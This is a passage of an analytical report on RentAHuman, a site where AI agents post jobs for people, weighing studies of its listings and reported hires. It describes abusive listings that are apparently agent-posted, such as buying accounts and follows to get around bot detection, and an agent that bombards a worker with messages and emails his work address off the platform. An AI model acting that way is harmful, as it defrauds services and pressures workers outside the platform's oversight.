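| API | 52 | 17.2% | 102,614 | 4,906 | 0.4% |
| MCP | 47 | 15.5% | 76,913 | 3,654 | 0.3% |
| Total | 303 | 100% | 568,948 | 29,953 | 0.8% |

The API and MCP together account for 99 listings, or 32.7%. Mehta and Deshkumar call this a lower bound on automated posting, because a program can also register as an ordinary website user. However, people may have been behind some of the 99, so the share of listings from AI agents could be lower.

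The five busiest accounts posted 49 of the 99 API and MCP listings, and one of them posted 20. API and MCP listings made up 24.3% of listings from 10 February onward, so their share must have been nearly 40% in the launch week. Mehta and Deshkumar think early users with automated tools gave way to ordinary visitors, but the drop may also have come from two or three busy accounts that stopped posting.

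Some of the listings were advertisements from people looking for work, not jobs. In May, YeckehZaare discarded about a fifth of the records he found, for this and similar reasons. The API and MCP would account for about 41% of the real tasks in February if a fifth of that month's listings should be discarded too and all of those came through the website.

The "human" label on 300 of the 303 listings hid all this from workers, but it is weak evidence that anyone meant to deceive them. Mehta and Deshkumar explain that "human" was the default for posts from programs, so probably few people had changed it. At least one person had, since an API account called OmegaAI Bot had the type "other", although Mehta and Deshkumar also write that every API and MCP listing had the "human" label.

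### Prices, places and applications

The median price was $25, and 37.5% of listings offered less than $10. Most listings (91.7%) were open to remote workers, and only 14 required someone to be in a particular place.

These percentages probably cover only the 168 listings still open on 20 February, rather than all 303. Fourteen is 8.3% of 168 but 4.6% of 303. The price figure also fits 168, since 63 of 168 is 37.5% and no whole number of listings out of 303 gives that percentage.

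A job can be open to remote workers and still require a body, so the high share of remote work is less surprising for a site that promised to give AI a body. For example, one listing that Futurism found, "My AI Agent Wants a Video of Your Hand", paid $10 for a video that a person could film at home. YeckehZaare had people read the May listings in full instead of relying on the location setting, and they found that 48.5% of the tasks involved some action in the physical world. The February figure mainly shows that few requesters needed someone at a specific address.

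The listings named 78 cities. The United States was the most common country, with 36 listings, followed by Pakistan with 15 and Canada with 7. Some of the listings from Pakistan may have come from job-seekers, such as one Futurism quoted who offered to handle email.

Half of the listings had at least 29 applications, and the most popular had 7,815. Mehta and Deshkumar give two totals for applications, 50,953 in the text and 29,953 in a table. The totals differ by exactly 21,000, so one of them is probably an editing mistake. The smaller total is more credible because the figures for the three routes add up to it and the percentages in the table match it.

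The 303 listings received 29,953 applications, an average of about 99 each, which is more than three times the median. The most popular listing received about a quarter of all applications. It must have come through the website, since neither the API nor the MCP listings had that many applications in total.

Mehta and Deshkumar report that 5.5% of views led to an application on website listings, compared with 4.8% on API and MCP listings, and they suggest that the API and MCP listings were less well written. This comparison is doubtful because one listing drew more than a third of the applications to website listings. Without it, website listings averaged 67 applications each, fewer than either API or MCP listings.

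### Bursts, templates and return addresses

To find out whether software had posted the listings, Mehta and Deshkumar looked for posts in quick succession, nearly identical titles and instructions to send results to a program.

The median gap between one listing and the next was 4 minutes for API and MCP listings and about 34 minutes for website listings. These gaps include posts from different accounts, so some only show that two unrelated users were active at the same time. Gaps between listings from the same account are better evidence. The table shows the five busiest API and MCP accounts.

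| Display names | Route | Listings | Median gap | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User, Claude, AnalogLabor | MCP | 20 | 28 seconds | Similar titles |
| ForgoneAI and a web domain | API | 9 | 43 seconds | Similar titles, results sent to a program |
| GroundAssist | API | 7 | 61 seconds | Results sent to a program |
| Cursor Agent, User | MCP | 7 | 84 seconds | Similar titles |
| OmegaAI Bot | API | 6 | 112 seconds | Similar titles |

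Software almost certainly sent the posts from the busiest account, because a person is unlikely to fill in a form 20 times at intervals of about half a minute. But a person could have listed the 20 tasks and told an AI assistant to post them all, or a simple script could have read them from a spreadsheet without using a language model.

This is also true of MCP, although the protocol was designed for AI. In the May MCP manual on Pkg Stats, RentAHuman's developers describe a test script that, without using an AI model, starts the server, sends it a hiring request in the right format and checks the reply. Requests like these show that a program was connected, but it need not be an AI agent.

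Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that the busiest account's display name was changed to make its posts harder to link. That is possible, but the account number stayed the same, which let them link the posts anyway. The name could also have changed because an assistant filled it in anew for each post, and both "User" and "Claude" look like software defaults.

Mehta and Deshkumar looked for similar titles using a standard function in the programming language Python, which scores the similarity of two texts from 0 to 1. The score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total length of both texts. For example, "Photograph a shop in Rome" and "Photograph a shop in Bath" share 21 of their 25 characters, so they score 0.84. Mehta and Deshkumar grouped titles that scored above 0.7 and found 55 groups of near-duplicates.

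The researchers consider such uniformity a sign that nobody wrote the titles separately by hand, but people also copy and paste. If each of the 55 groups of near-duplicates has at least two listings, together they contain at least 110, which is more than the 99 listings that came through the API and MCP. So some of the near-duplicates must have come from the website, where a person could easily have reused an old advertisement.

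Thirty-three listings contained links to other sites, and 13 of these came through the API or MCP. The clearest case is GroundAssist, which asked workers to phone a public library, confirm its opening hours and submit the answer to a web address, where a program could collect it. Mehta and Deshkumar call this a closed loop, in which software orders the check and receives the result without anyone reviewing it.

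Some of the addresses would not have worked, however, because they were the kind every computer uses to refer to itself. A worker who opened one would have reached their own machine instead of GroundAssist's. This looks more like a developer's experiment than a finished system. Other listings had temporary public addresses that could have worked. Even then, a person may have chosen the library and read the answers later, as people do with an online survey.

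Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that people can use API keys and that an MCP connection may have a person behind it, but they argue that the signs are independent and together confirm a "non-manual origin". This is reasonable if it means that software sent the posts. The signs are little evidence of who had the idea, because a person running one short script would produce all three at once, with posts that come quickly, have similar titles and give the same return address.

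### A robot shell and a coding assistant

Two of the accounts come closer to what RentAHuman advertised. One, with the display name "Bubo Dangerson", offered a 3D modeller $90 to design the shell of a companion robot. The listing came through MCP, specified the dimensions and the positions of the screws and camera holes, and included the sentence "I need a body." It received 31 applications.

Mehta and Deshkumar consider the technical detail and the account's rapid posting consistent with an agent having written the listing by itself. A language model may well have written the text, but the shell had to fit a real camera and electronics, which somebody presumably owned or planned to buy. A hobbyist building a robot for an AI agent would have the measurements and might enjoy having the agent place the order in the first person.

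The other account used the names "Cursor Agent" and "User" and posted seven programming and design jobs. Cursor is a code editor with a built-in AI assistant. Mehta and Deshkumar conclude that a coding assistant can pass parts of its work to people, possibly without the developer noticing.

A more ordinary explanation is that the developer asked the assistant to hire someone. RentAHuman's manual on Pkg Stats includes instructions for adding the MCP server to Cursor's settings and then typing a request in the chat to rent a particular person for a quick task. From outside, a job posted this way would look the same as one posted by an assistant that had been asked only for a finished program and had decided to hire a designer. That second kind of decision is what would make RentAHuman new. The editor's chat history would show whether the developer or the assistant first suggested hiring someone.

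### How two coders identified abuse

Two coders independently decided whether each listing was relevant to security and sorted the relevant ones into classes of abuse. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on final labels.

Mehta and Deshkumar measured the coders' agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. This correction matters when most listings are harmless, because two coders who marked a few at random would still agree on most of the rest. The formula is

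κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders read 100 listings and each marks 17 as abusive. Both mark the same 15 and both leave 81 unmarked, so they agree on 96. If each had picked 17 at random, they would have agreed on about 72. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72), or about 0.86.

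Mehta and Deshkumar report the same value for the decision about security relevance and 0.81 for the choice of class. Both indicate high agreement between the coders, who disagreed most about whether a listing was account fraud or identity fraud.

Kappa measures how consistently two people applied the same rules, not whether the rules were sensible. For example, both coders marked an MCP listing for someone to meet a man at a venue in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. A stranger who knows where and when to find a man could be a threat, but the request also looks a lot like a joke or a demonstration among friends.

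### Six classes of abuse

| Class | Listings | What the requester wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | Accounts on other companies' services, often in large numbers |
| Identity fraud | 4 | Someone to pose as another person, for example in job interviews |
| Reconnaissance | 12 | Information about a place, an organisation or a person |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | Paid followers and comments |
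| Getting past login checks | 1 | Help with one-time security codes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | Sign-ups to financial services through links that earn a bonus |

The clearest cases involved false identities. One requester wanted someone to pose as the person in a false professional profile, first in interviews and then in daily work. Others wanted large numbers of accounts that would appear to belong to different people. Workers who accepted these jobs could take part in fraud, sometimes without realizing it.

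The request for help with security codes received 79 applications, and one of the account-fraud listings received 87, compared with a median of 29 for all listings. Many applicants may not have realised what the work was for, or may have applied to every listing.

Mehta and Deshkumar give the median price of abusive work as $25 in their summary but as less than $25 later in the paper. Either way, abusive work cost about the same as other work on the site.

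Reconnaissance is the largest class and the least convincing. Seven of its 12 listings came from GroundAssist and asked for phone calls about a library's opening hours, which are public information. Another offered $10 for a photograph of a glacier with its location attached. Mehta and Deshkumar rightly argue that someone could use the same method to find out when a building is empty or whether a person is at home, but these listings are weak evidence that anyone had done so. A more worrying listing asked a worker to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them.

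Mehta and Deshkumar stress that RentAHuman gives programs "physical-world" reach, which they see as its main difference from older services that sold solved CAPTCHAs or fake accounts. In their comparison, only RentAHuman fully combines an API, a public website, escrow, physical work and freedom to order anything. Yet few of the abusive jobs in their sample were physical. Only five of the reconnaissance listings involved something other than phone calls, and the other classes were mostly screen work. People had paid for fake accounts and followers on other crowdwork sites long before 2026.

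### The screening rules

Mehta and Deshkumar also tested whether RentAHuman could have caught abusive listings with simple methods. They wrote seven rules that look for certain wording or for suspicious combinations, such as a very low price with many spots. The rules flagged 52 listings (17.2%), and the coders had marked all but one of these as security-relevant.

The test counted 51 flagged listings as abuse, but the six classes contain only 35, so at least 16 are missing from the table of classes. Those listings may have been security-relevant but hard to classify, or Mehta and Deshkumar may have changed their definition between the two counts. The rule for cheap jobs with many spots supposedly found 34 abusive listings on its own, nearly as many as all six classes contain. Depending on the count, between 12% and 17% of the listings were abusive.

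The single false positive is weaker evidence of the rules' accuracy than it seems. Mehta and Deshkumar wrote the rules after the coders had finished, so the rules could not influence the coders, but they tested the rules on the same 303 listings, whose wording they already knew. A fair test would need new listings. They also did not report how many abusive listings the rules missed, and they did not count obvious tests and spam as false positives.

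Keyword rules did badly in a different test on the same marketplace. For his study of the May listings, YeckehZaare wrote rules to detect what kind of proof a requester wanted and compared the results with human readers' judgments. The rules found only about a tenth of the listings that asked workers to prove their identity. They marked 169 listings as asking for proof of location, but the readers rejected 120 of those. The results show how easily a rule can mistake the mention of a place or an account for a request for proof, although detecting such requests is a different task from detecting fraud.

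The rule that flags cheap jobs with many spots might also cause more false alarms now, because by December RentAHuman itself was selling sign campaigns and data collection, which may need many people for the same small job.

A few of the February listings were so blatant that a basic filter would have stopped them. Some asked for dozens of accounts and stayed online until they closed. RentAHuman could have sent flagged listings to a person for review, so a false alarm would only have delayed a legitimate listing.

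Mehta and Deshkumar also recommend that RentAHuman limit how quickly one account can post, require a person's approval for risky jobs, and show workers whether a listing came through the website, the API or MCP. The last change would be easy, since the account number already contained this information.

### Why the fill rate was so low

Requesters had accepted workers for only 0.8% of the 12,049 spots on offer. This comes to about 96 spots, or roughly one for every 310 applications.

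Elsewhere in the paper, Mehta and Deshkumar write that 97.4% of listings were at least partly filled. The two figures cannot both be right. If 97.4% of the 303 listings had each hired at least one person, they would have filled at least 295 spots, about three times as many as the fill rate allows. Mehta and Deshkumar may have meant the reverse, that 97.4% of listings had hired nobody. Only eight listings would then have hired anyone, which would fit better with the rest of the data.

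The fill rate is also easy to misread because it counts spots, not listings. A few jobs with many spots can make the whole board look inactive. If ten people each posted an errand and hired someone, while one advertiser sought 500 followers and accepted none, the fill rate would be about 2%, even though ten of the eleven requesters had hired somebody.

Some listings were also new and might have been filled later, but this cannot explain much, since 57.1% of the listings were at least 11 days old.

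Mehta and Deshkumar suspect a more troubling explanation, that many requesters got free work from applicants they never hired, as in their own trial with the Instagram page. They also found that 35 of the 37 listings marked "completed" showed no filled spots. From this they infer that the practice was widespread and that requesters exploited it systematically.

The trial doesn't show that the requester planned this. The requester may have posted the job to try out the site and forgotten about it, or been unable to deal with hundreds of applications for a task that takes a few seconds. Many jobs also can't be done in advance; for example, nobody can collect a package until the requester tells them where it is.

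There are several other ways in which a listing could be "completed" without anyone being hired through it:

- The requester might have found someone elsewhere. One of the screening rules flagged 18 listings that directed workers to contact or payment outside the platform, and RentAHuman would not necessarily have recorded those hires.
- The requester might have booked a worker directly from the directory and then closed the listing.
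- Job-seekers who had advertised themselves on the board might have marked their posts as completed when they no longer needed them. Developers might have done the same with test posts.
- The count of filled spots might have been wrong, since the site had other faults that month.

YeckehZaare warns against treating the "cancelled" listings in May as failed or rejected work. Similarly, "completed" in February does not necessarily mean the work was done, because requesters may have used that status simply to remove a listing.

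Only one case of unpaid work has been confirmed, though it is plausible that there were others. Researchers could estimate how common it was by asking a random sample of applicants whether they had done any work before the requester accepted them, and whether they were paid. RentAHuman could also compare the completed listings with its escrow records.

### The same marketplace in May

YeckehZaare's study is the closest thing to a follow-up, but he looked at what workers had to reveal or do to prove they had finished a job. Two coders read each of the 981 listings, and a third person settled disagreements. Their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.76 to 1.00, depending on the requirement. He had no data on hiring or payment, so his study can't confirm or correct the February fill rate.

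Requesters often wanted more than a message that the work was done. Of the 779 real tasks, 37.1% asked for a photograph, 30.9% for something that identified the worker and 24.4% for the use of an outside account. About a fifth involved repeated work or checks. YeckehZaare rated each listing from 0 to 5 by how much it demanded, and 56.2% scored 4 or 5. He chose the scale without asking workers which requirements they minded most. A worker may mind showing their identity more than taking three photographs. Some requirements were also part of the job itself.

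Interest also seemed to have cooled. Only 404 of the 779 May listings showed any applications, while half of the February listings had at least 29. The size of the drop is uncertain because the studies selected their listings differently and many of the May listings had been cancelled, perhaps before anyone could apply.

YeckehZaare also compared listings labelled as coming from an agent or bot with those labelled human. He checked whether each listing required physical action, proof of location or repeated checks. At least one of these applied to 54 of the 72 agent or bot listings (75.0%) and 374 of the 676 human ones (55.3%). The odds were about 3 to 1 in the first group and 1.24 to 1 in the second, an odds ratio of 2.4.

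One would expect this if agents mainly hired people for things software cannot do. But YeckehZaare chose the comparison after looking at the data, which makes a chance result more likely, and he presents it as a hypothesis for a new study. The 72 listings also came from only 20 display names, and 30 of the listings were research fieldwork, all of which met the criteria. When he left out fieldwork and compared listings within the same categories, the odds ratio was 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 4.3, which includes 1, the value that would mean no difference.

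## The jobs that made the news

Reporters mostly wrote about single jobs, and several outlets covered the same few: a person holding a sign, a beer delivery, a preacher, a pigeon count and a package at a post office. One such job can show that a hire is possible, if somebody did the work and was paid, but not how common such hires are, because journalists and the company both choose the ones that make a good story. Reporters could read the public posts and talk to the people involved, but they rarely saw the agent's instructions or records, so it is hard to tell from their stories how far the agent acted alone.

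For some of the best-known jobs there is only a listing, with no sign that anyone ever did the work.

### The sign

During launch week, a requester named "Symbient" offered $100 for someone to stand in a crowded place with a sign reading "An AI paid me to hold this sign". The Decoder described Symbient as an AI that wanted help because it had no arms, but did not name an operator.

Gizmodo looked at what was probably the same listing and found that it was a contest. Entrants had to hold up the sign and send pictures to a Twitter account, which would choose only three people to pay. If 60 people had entered and each winner had received $100, the average would have been $5 per person. Gizmodo also reported that the sign promoted an AI company. Neither outlet reported a winner or a payment.

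Other versions followed, including one that spread widely online and added "(pride not included)" to the text, Becher writes. By late March, RentAHuman's front page showed a man at Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo with a poster saying that an AI had hired him to hold it. Wilkins, in *Why Does Every Case of AI Hiring a Human*, called this a seemingly successful hire but did not say who posted the job or what it paid.

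The $70 sign job in Budapest is better documented. The client was an artist, although the sign named an AI as the employer. Requesters dictate what these signs say, so a photograph of someone holding one is not evidence of who hired them.

### Beer for a convention

In February, Semafor reported in a short item based on WIRED's coverage that an agent helping to run a convention paid a person to deliver beer after detecting that supplies were low. Semafor did not give the price or name the agent's operator. The reported payment suggests that the beer arrived.

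This is the publicised job closest to the original idea. The need was real, came up while the agent was working on something else, and required someone to carry things. If the agent decided by itself to hire a person, it did something no program on Mechanical Turk had done.

But how much the agent did on its own depends on how it "noticed". It could not look into the fridge. It might have read a stock list or sales figures and decided for itself what to do, or it might have been running an errand for a volunteer who messaged it that the beer was running out and asked it to get more. The messages the agent received in the hour before the hire would show which it was.

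An agent could also have ordered the beer from a shop that delivers, and a person would still have carried it. The job made no use of RentAHuman's advantage, which is that a requester can ask for things no shop offers.

### A check of secret keys

In the platform's first days, Gizmodo found only one person who said he had finished a task and been paid. That person, Pierre Vannier, head of a startup called Flint Company, wrote on Twitter that an agent had rented him to check "all API_KEYS in the env files" and that everything was fine. He said he was paid in cryptocurrency. Gizmodo did not report the amount or who operated the agent.

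This is an odd job to give a stranger. Env files are text files where developers keep the passwords and API keys a program needs, so an agent that hired an unknown worker to look through them would be giving that worker access to its operator's accounts. Vannier may already have had access because the agent belonged to him or to someone he worked with, or he may have been joking.

### Preachers for a religion from Moltbook

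According to Landes, agents running on OpenClaw created a religion called Crustafarianism, with its own Church of Molt, out of a discussion on Moltbook. Its imagery comes from the way crustaceans shed their shells. But Landes also cites an analysis by the researcher Ning Li, who concluded that people posing as agents had probably written many Moltbook posts, so it is uncertain whether agents invented the religion.

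An account named Memeothy, which called itself a prophet of the religion, then supposedly used RentAHuman to hire people to preach it. According to the most detailed account, an unsigned article titled *AI Agents Are Now Hiring Humans*, the preacher was to walk around San Francisco's technology district, visit the headquarters of AI companies and start conversations about the religion. Memeothy also announced a second booking, in Argentina on 5 February. The article gives the pay as roughly $400 in cryptocurrency (0.128 ether), but it is unclear whether this covered one booking or both.

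The preacher in San Francisco was Liteplo, RentAHuman's founder. He joked on X about having to explain to his girlfriend that a Crustafarian had hired him. The article calls this the platform's first completed transaction, but it doesn't describe any conversation he had about the religion. It also doesn't link to the payment. Ether transfers are public, so a transaction number would have let readers check that the money moved.

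The German newspaper Die Zeit investigated the story, and Artificial Studio's *The AI story that was too good to be true* (2026) retells its findings in English. Artificial Studio sells AI tools and ends the article with an advertisement for them, which is a reason to treat its harsher conclusions with caution, but the reporting it describes is specific. The journalist Eva Wolfangel spoke to three people who had said publicly that Memeothy had hired them. All three admitted that they had contacted the account first and made the arrangements in private messages on X, without using RentAHuman. Liteplo was probably not among them, because he and Tani did not answer the newspaper's questions.

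Wolfangel also wrote to Memeothy through RentAHuman. The answers took more than a week and suggested moving to X because of "technical problems". Artificial Studio takes the delay as a strong sign that a person was replying. But the operator may have run the agent only now and then, or messages on the site may not have been getting through. In any of these cases, Memeothy does not look like an agent that was busy recruiting on the platform.

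Christopher Helm, a business informatics researcher whose company builds AI software, discovered that anyone could read RentAHuman's internal data without a password. In February he downloaded about 500,000 profiles, and every one showed zero under "Total Bookings". Artificial Studio concludes that nobody had completed a job through the site.

That goes too far, because the field may have counted only direct bookings and left out bounties, or the software may never have updated it. Mehta and Deshkumar found listings with accepted workers in the same month, and Tani soon claimed thousands of fulfilled jobs. But the zeros are harder to reconcile with the preaching story. By all accounts Memeothy booked Liteplo directly, so Liteplo's profile should have shown at least one booking if the counter worked.

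Some people may have preached for Memeothy, and Memeothy may have paid them. But there is very little evidence that an agent searched RentAHuman's directory and chose a stranger.

### The post office, the pigeons and other listings

During launch week, a San Francisco listing offered $40 for picking up a package from a downtown post office. About 30 people applied, but after two days nobody had completed the job, Wilkins reported. He did not say whether an agent had posted it, and later articles mentioned the offer but not the outcome.

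Thirty people applied, so a shortage of workers can't have been the reason. The requester may never have read the applications, or may have been unable to choose among strangers with empty profiles. The listing quoted by The Decoder also mentions a "registered package", which complicates the errand because post offices normally require a signature and hand over registered mail only to the addressee or someone with the addressee's permission. An agent can send a worker to the counter, but a person still has to authorise the worker to take the package. That person would also be trusting a stranger, paid $40, with something valuable enough to register.

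The evidence for the pigeon count is even weaker. Semafor listed it among the site's job advertisements, at $30 an hour in Washington, but did not report that anyone had taken the job. The table includes this and other listings that outlets described without confirming that the work was done.

| Task | Pay offered | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Count pigeons in Washington | $30 an hour | Semafor |
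| Deliver gummies containing CBD, a substance from the cannabis plant | $75 an hour | Semafor |
| Play exhibition badminton | $100 an hour | Semafor |
| Pick up a registered package in San Francisco | $40 | Wilkins |
| Photograph something an AI would find "fascinating or confusing" | $5 | The Decoder |
| Promote a cryptography startup in the street | $25 | Wilkins |
| Review cartoons made with AI | $5 | Wilkins |

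Some of these may have been job-seekers' advertisements. "Play exhibition badminton" at $100 an hour, for example, could easily be a badminton player's offer.

The pigeon count is also harder to verify than the sign job. If a worker reports 212 pigeons, the requester can't easily tell whether the worker counted them or made up the number. A photograph would show only the birds in one place at one moment. Hiring a second counter would double the cost, and two honest counts might differ.

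### Following and upvoting for a dollar

The cheapest jobs involved no travel. One listing, reported by Wilkins, offered $1 to "subscribe to my human on Twitter", which would benefit the agent's operator. Another offered $1 for upvoting a social media post. David Montgomery, an AI engineer in Denver, applied for it and got no reply, according to The Debrief's *Are AI Agents Hiring Humans to Do ‘Meatspace’ Tasks*, which drew on reporting by Nature.

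Software can press a button faster than a person and for less money, but each account can follow a page only once. A requester who wants 500 followers needs 500 accounts, and social networks try to stop programs from creating them. The networks ask for a phone number or a CAPTCHA at registration, and later look for accounts that behave like software, for example by following the same pages within seconds of each other. A network that finds such accounts can delete them, which also removes the followers they provided.

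An existing Instagram user's account has a history, friends and irregular patterns of use. Mehta and Deshkumar argue that buying a follow from such a person gets around the detection systems because the behaviour is human. The worker's labour is worth almost nothing, so the requester is paying for the use of an account that looks genuine. At $1 each, 500 follows would cost $500 before any fees.

Mehta and Deshkumar overstate slightly when they treat bought follows as impossible to tell from ordinary ones. If several hundred people in dozens of countries suddenly follow a small local page on the same afternoon, the network may well detect the pattern, even though every account is real. Deciding which followers to remove would be harder.

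These jobs need people mainly because other websites try to keep programs out, so they are weak evidence for RentAHuman's claim that AI needs human bodies.

### The lobster and the disputed $270

In the most detailed case, an agent named Lobsty Klawfman, after the comedian Andy Kaufman, hired a man in Mexico in March 2026 to put a lobster back in the sea. Its operators, who used the pseudonym Quiet Operator, told Wilkins that the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model and that they had trained it on the work of comedians such as Joan Rivers and Norm Macdonald.

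They said the agent had come up with the idea by itself. After emailing quite a few of about 70 candidates on RentAHuman, it chose Karim Alejandro Vazquez Alvarez, a content creator in Puerto Vallarta who describes himself as a PR expert. On 24 March he posted a picture of a spiny lobster in a plastic tub, rented a dinghy and uploaded pictures of the release. The agent's X account complained that they had agreed on video. Alvarez then posted underwater footage of the lobster on the seabed.

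Someone did the job, and the public could watch most of it. The operators said they were "pretty hands off" and had stepped in only a few times, to make sure the lobster would be well treated. But they also told Wilkins that the agent could not see photos or videos, so they described the pictures to it. When the footage left out the moment of release, they told the agent, and it scolded Alvarez. The operators insisted that the agent's words were its own, which may be true, but the complaint relied on people checking the footage.

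The agent could not review the proof itself, partly because of how the operators chose to set it up. Claude Sonnet can interpret still images, so they could probably have let the agent see at least the photographs.

The agent's account wrote that the $270 had been released from escrow, but Alvarez wrote that he had spent two days on the job "only to be ignored and not get paid". He did not respond to Wilkins's request for comment. The operators told Wilkins that they had sent the payment but that something might have gone wrong, because RentAHuman "barely works for human users".

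Both sides could be telling the truth. Releasing money from escrow instructs the platform to pay the worker, who doesn't have the money until it reaches his bank account or wallet. A mistake in his payout details or a fault on the site could have delayed it. Becher had reported two weeks earlier that the founders were fixing payment errors by hand. The agent had also written "I have paid $270" while it was still asking for the video, so it may have meant only the deposit.

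RentAHuman's escrow record and the payment company's record of the transfer would show what happened to the payment. Wilkins reported neither, and he did not say whether Alvarez ever received the money. Alvarez had finished the job, and the agent was telling him in public that it had paid. It made little difference to him whether the agent, its operators or the platform was at fault.

### The publicity-stunt criticism

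Wilkins used the lobster to argue that every known case of an AI hiring a human looks like a publicity stunt. He thought the sign jobs were obviously not very useful. Most of the other listings he saw were either chores that a person had plainly posted or programming work that AI companies say their models can already do, which left very little that an agent would need a person for. The lobster did not help conservation either, he wrote, since a single Mexican boat can catch more than 100 pounds of lobster a day and the species is not threatened. It was not good advertising either, as hardly anyone liked the posts.

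HRD's *AI's latest side hustle* distinguished ordinary errands on the site from jobs that seemed designed to attract attention online, and Landes thought the nonsense tasks were probably meant to add to the excitement about agents. Two more reported jobs, a flower delivery and a round of Valentine's Day flyers, turned out to be advertising for AI companies.

The criticism is convincing for the jobs it covers, but those jobs are a skewed sample. A requester who wants attention posts about the hire on X, and RentAHuman puts a striking photograph on its front page. Someone whose agent paid $15 for a picture of a shop window has no reason to tell anyone. Stunts would therefore dominate the news even if they were a small share of hires. Wilkins also read through the listings, which is better evidence, but they don't show what was booked privately.

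A stunt can also be a real job. Companies have long paid people to stand in the street with advertisements, and a worker paid $70 to hold a sign earns the same amount even if the message is silly. But the customers for the sign campaigns on RentAHuman's December homepage are advertisers, who can decide to run one without an AI agent.

Artificial Studio makes a much stronger accusation, that the whole business was a scheme to raise the value of the web address and sell it. Its main evidence is a post from 11 February in which Liteplo wrote that this could become "the most profitable domain trade of the decade". The address AI.com had recently sold for $70 million. Liteplo may have considered a sale or been boasting about a cheap purchase. But the company later joined Y Combinator and was still selling services under the same name in December, which is hard to reconcile with a plan for a quick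 sale.

The best reply to Wilkins is that people stage the first demonstrations of almost any service. In the 1850s, Elisha Otis stood on a raised platform at an exhibition in New York and had an assistant cut the rope, to show that his safety brake would stop the fall. This was showmanship, but it tested what buyers doubted. The sign jobs are poor demonstrations by that standard, because they show only that a person will hold up a sign for money, which nobody doubted. A photograph of the sign doesn't show whether an agent can recognise that it needs someone, choose a suitable person, check the work and pay, which are the abilities in doubt.

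The lobster job was a better test because it covered more of these steps, and it went wrong at the last two. The beer delivery might be an even better test if the agent's records were public. RentAHuman says on its Y Combinator page that it has handled more practical work, such as picking up supplies and organising a local event, but it has not described any of these jobs in as much detail as Wilkins described the lobster's release.

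## What happened to people who offered themselves for hire

In February 2026, the WIRED reporter Reece Rogers spent two days looking for work on RentAHuman in San Francisco and earned nothing. He was used to odd jobs, having worked at snack stands in a grocery store and sold his blood plasma, according to his article, which Ars Technica republished on 13 February.

When he tried to add a bank account during registration, the site showed an error and suggested a cryptocurrency wallet instead, according to *There was a request for sex, but that's not my field* (2026), an article from the Belarusian technology site Devby.

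Rogers first asked for $20 an hour, under the site's default of $50. Nobody wrote to him that afternoon, so he cut his rate to $5, far below San Francisco's minimum wage. Wilkins writes that Rogers still heard nothing.

A lower rate could help Rogers only if requesters were comparing prices. His profile was one of several hundred thousand, and requesters who posted bounties instead of searching the directory would never have seen his rate. His profile was also new, so it presumably had no reviews. The lack of offers probably had more to do with how few requesters were searching than with what they would pay.

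He then applied for three bounties.

### A podcast about RentAHuman

The first bounty offered $10 for listening to a podcast and posting about it on X, but Rogers never got an answer. According to Devby's article, the podcast featured RentAHuman's founder, so the requester wanted a worker to advertise the site that listed the job.

This attempt shows little about agents as managers, because it is unclear whether any person or agent read his application. An applicant can't tell whether a requester has hundreds of applicants, has lost interest, or is an agent that somebody has switched off. By May, RentAHuman was automatically rejecting the remaining applicants once a bounty was full, but this doesn't help if the requester never fills it.

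The pay was also low. If the podcast lasted an hour, listening to it and writing the post would have paid less than $10 an hour. A keen applicant might have listened before applying and earned nothing, much as the researchers in February followed an Instagram page for a requester who never hired them.

### Flowers for Anthropic

The second job came from an agent called Adi, which offered $110 for delivering flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. The delivery was meant as an AI's thanks to the people who made Claude. Adi accepted Rogers for the job almost immediately.

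Rogers then realised the delivery was a promotion for an AI startup. We Got This Covered reported that he also had to post about it on social media to get paid. He decided not to go through with it and ignored a follow-up message that evening.

When Rogers logged in the next day, he found ten messages from Adi, some only half an hour apart, asking whether the flowers had arrived. Adi also began emailing his work address. He wrote that he had had micromanagers before, but "these incessant messages from an AI employer gave me the ick".

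Adi did some of a manager's work competently, hiring someone quickly and keeping track of the missing delivery. But when Rogers didn't reply, it kept asking him the same question. After three or four unanswered messages, a human manager would probably have concluded that he had dropped out and offered the job to the next applicant.

The repeated reminders may have come from an agent running on a timer, which is a common setup. Each time such an agent starts, the model checks the task, finds no delivery and writes a reminder. Unless the operator has set a limit or the model takes its earlier reminders into account, it will write another at the next start. RentAHuman could have prevented this by limiting how many unanswered messages a requester can send.

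Sending reminders also takes an agent almost no effort. A person who reminds a worker every half hour gives up part of their own day, which is usually enough to make them stop.

An agent with a web search tool could have found the reporter's work email address without any access to his account, since such addresses are usually easy to find online. But the emails moved the conversation off the platform, where an administrator would presumably look for evidence in a dispute.

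In fairness to Adi, Rogers had applied for the job and then stopped answering without cancelling it. He also turned down the only job for which anyone clearly hired him, so his test doesn't show that RentAHuman would have failed to pay him. As a journalist who covers AI companies, he had a good reason not to advertise one, but someone else might have been happy to make a delivery and write a post for $110. That money may have had to cover the flowers, though, since the phrase in Devby's article is "$110 bouquet".

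According to the same article, a human user had planned the stunt to promote the startup. If so, a person chose the job and its purpose and left the agent the tedious work of chasing the worker.

### Flyers that were not ready

For his third attempt, Rogers agreed to put up Valentine's Day flyers for 50 cents each. He took a cab to collect them, and on the way his contact changed the meeting place. At the new location, he was told that the flyers weren't ready and to come back in the afternoon, The Decoder reported. He gave up, having lost the cab fare.

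The flyers paid 50 cents each, so a $15 cab ride would have used up the pay for the first 30. Escrow would not normally cover the cost of a wasted trip.

The job also depended on people on the requester's side to print the flyers and hand them over. An agent can't see whether flyers are ready, so it has to rely on a message from a person or from the print shop's computer system. Perhaps an agent sent Rogers out on bad information, or perhaps the organisers were running late. A careful dispatcher, human or not, would have waited for confirmation that the flyers had been printed before sending anyone to collect them.

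All three jobs advertised AI companies, and Rogers called RentAHuman "an extension of the circular AI hype machine". Wilkins goes further and concludes that AI agents are badly equipped to act even as middlemen. Rogers's experience only weakly supports this. He clearly dealt with an agent in only one of the three jobs, the flower delivery, and that job failed because he withdrew. A person could just as easily have caused the other two failures.

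### An engineer and some scientists

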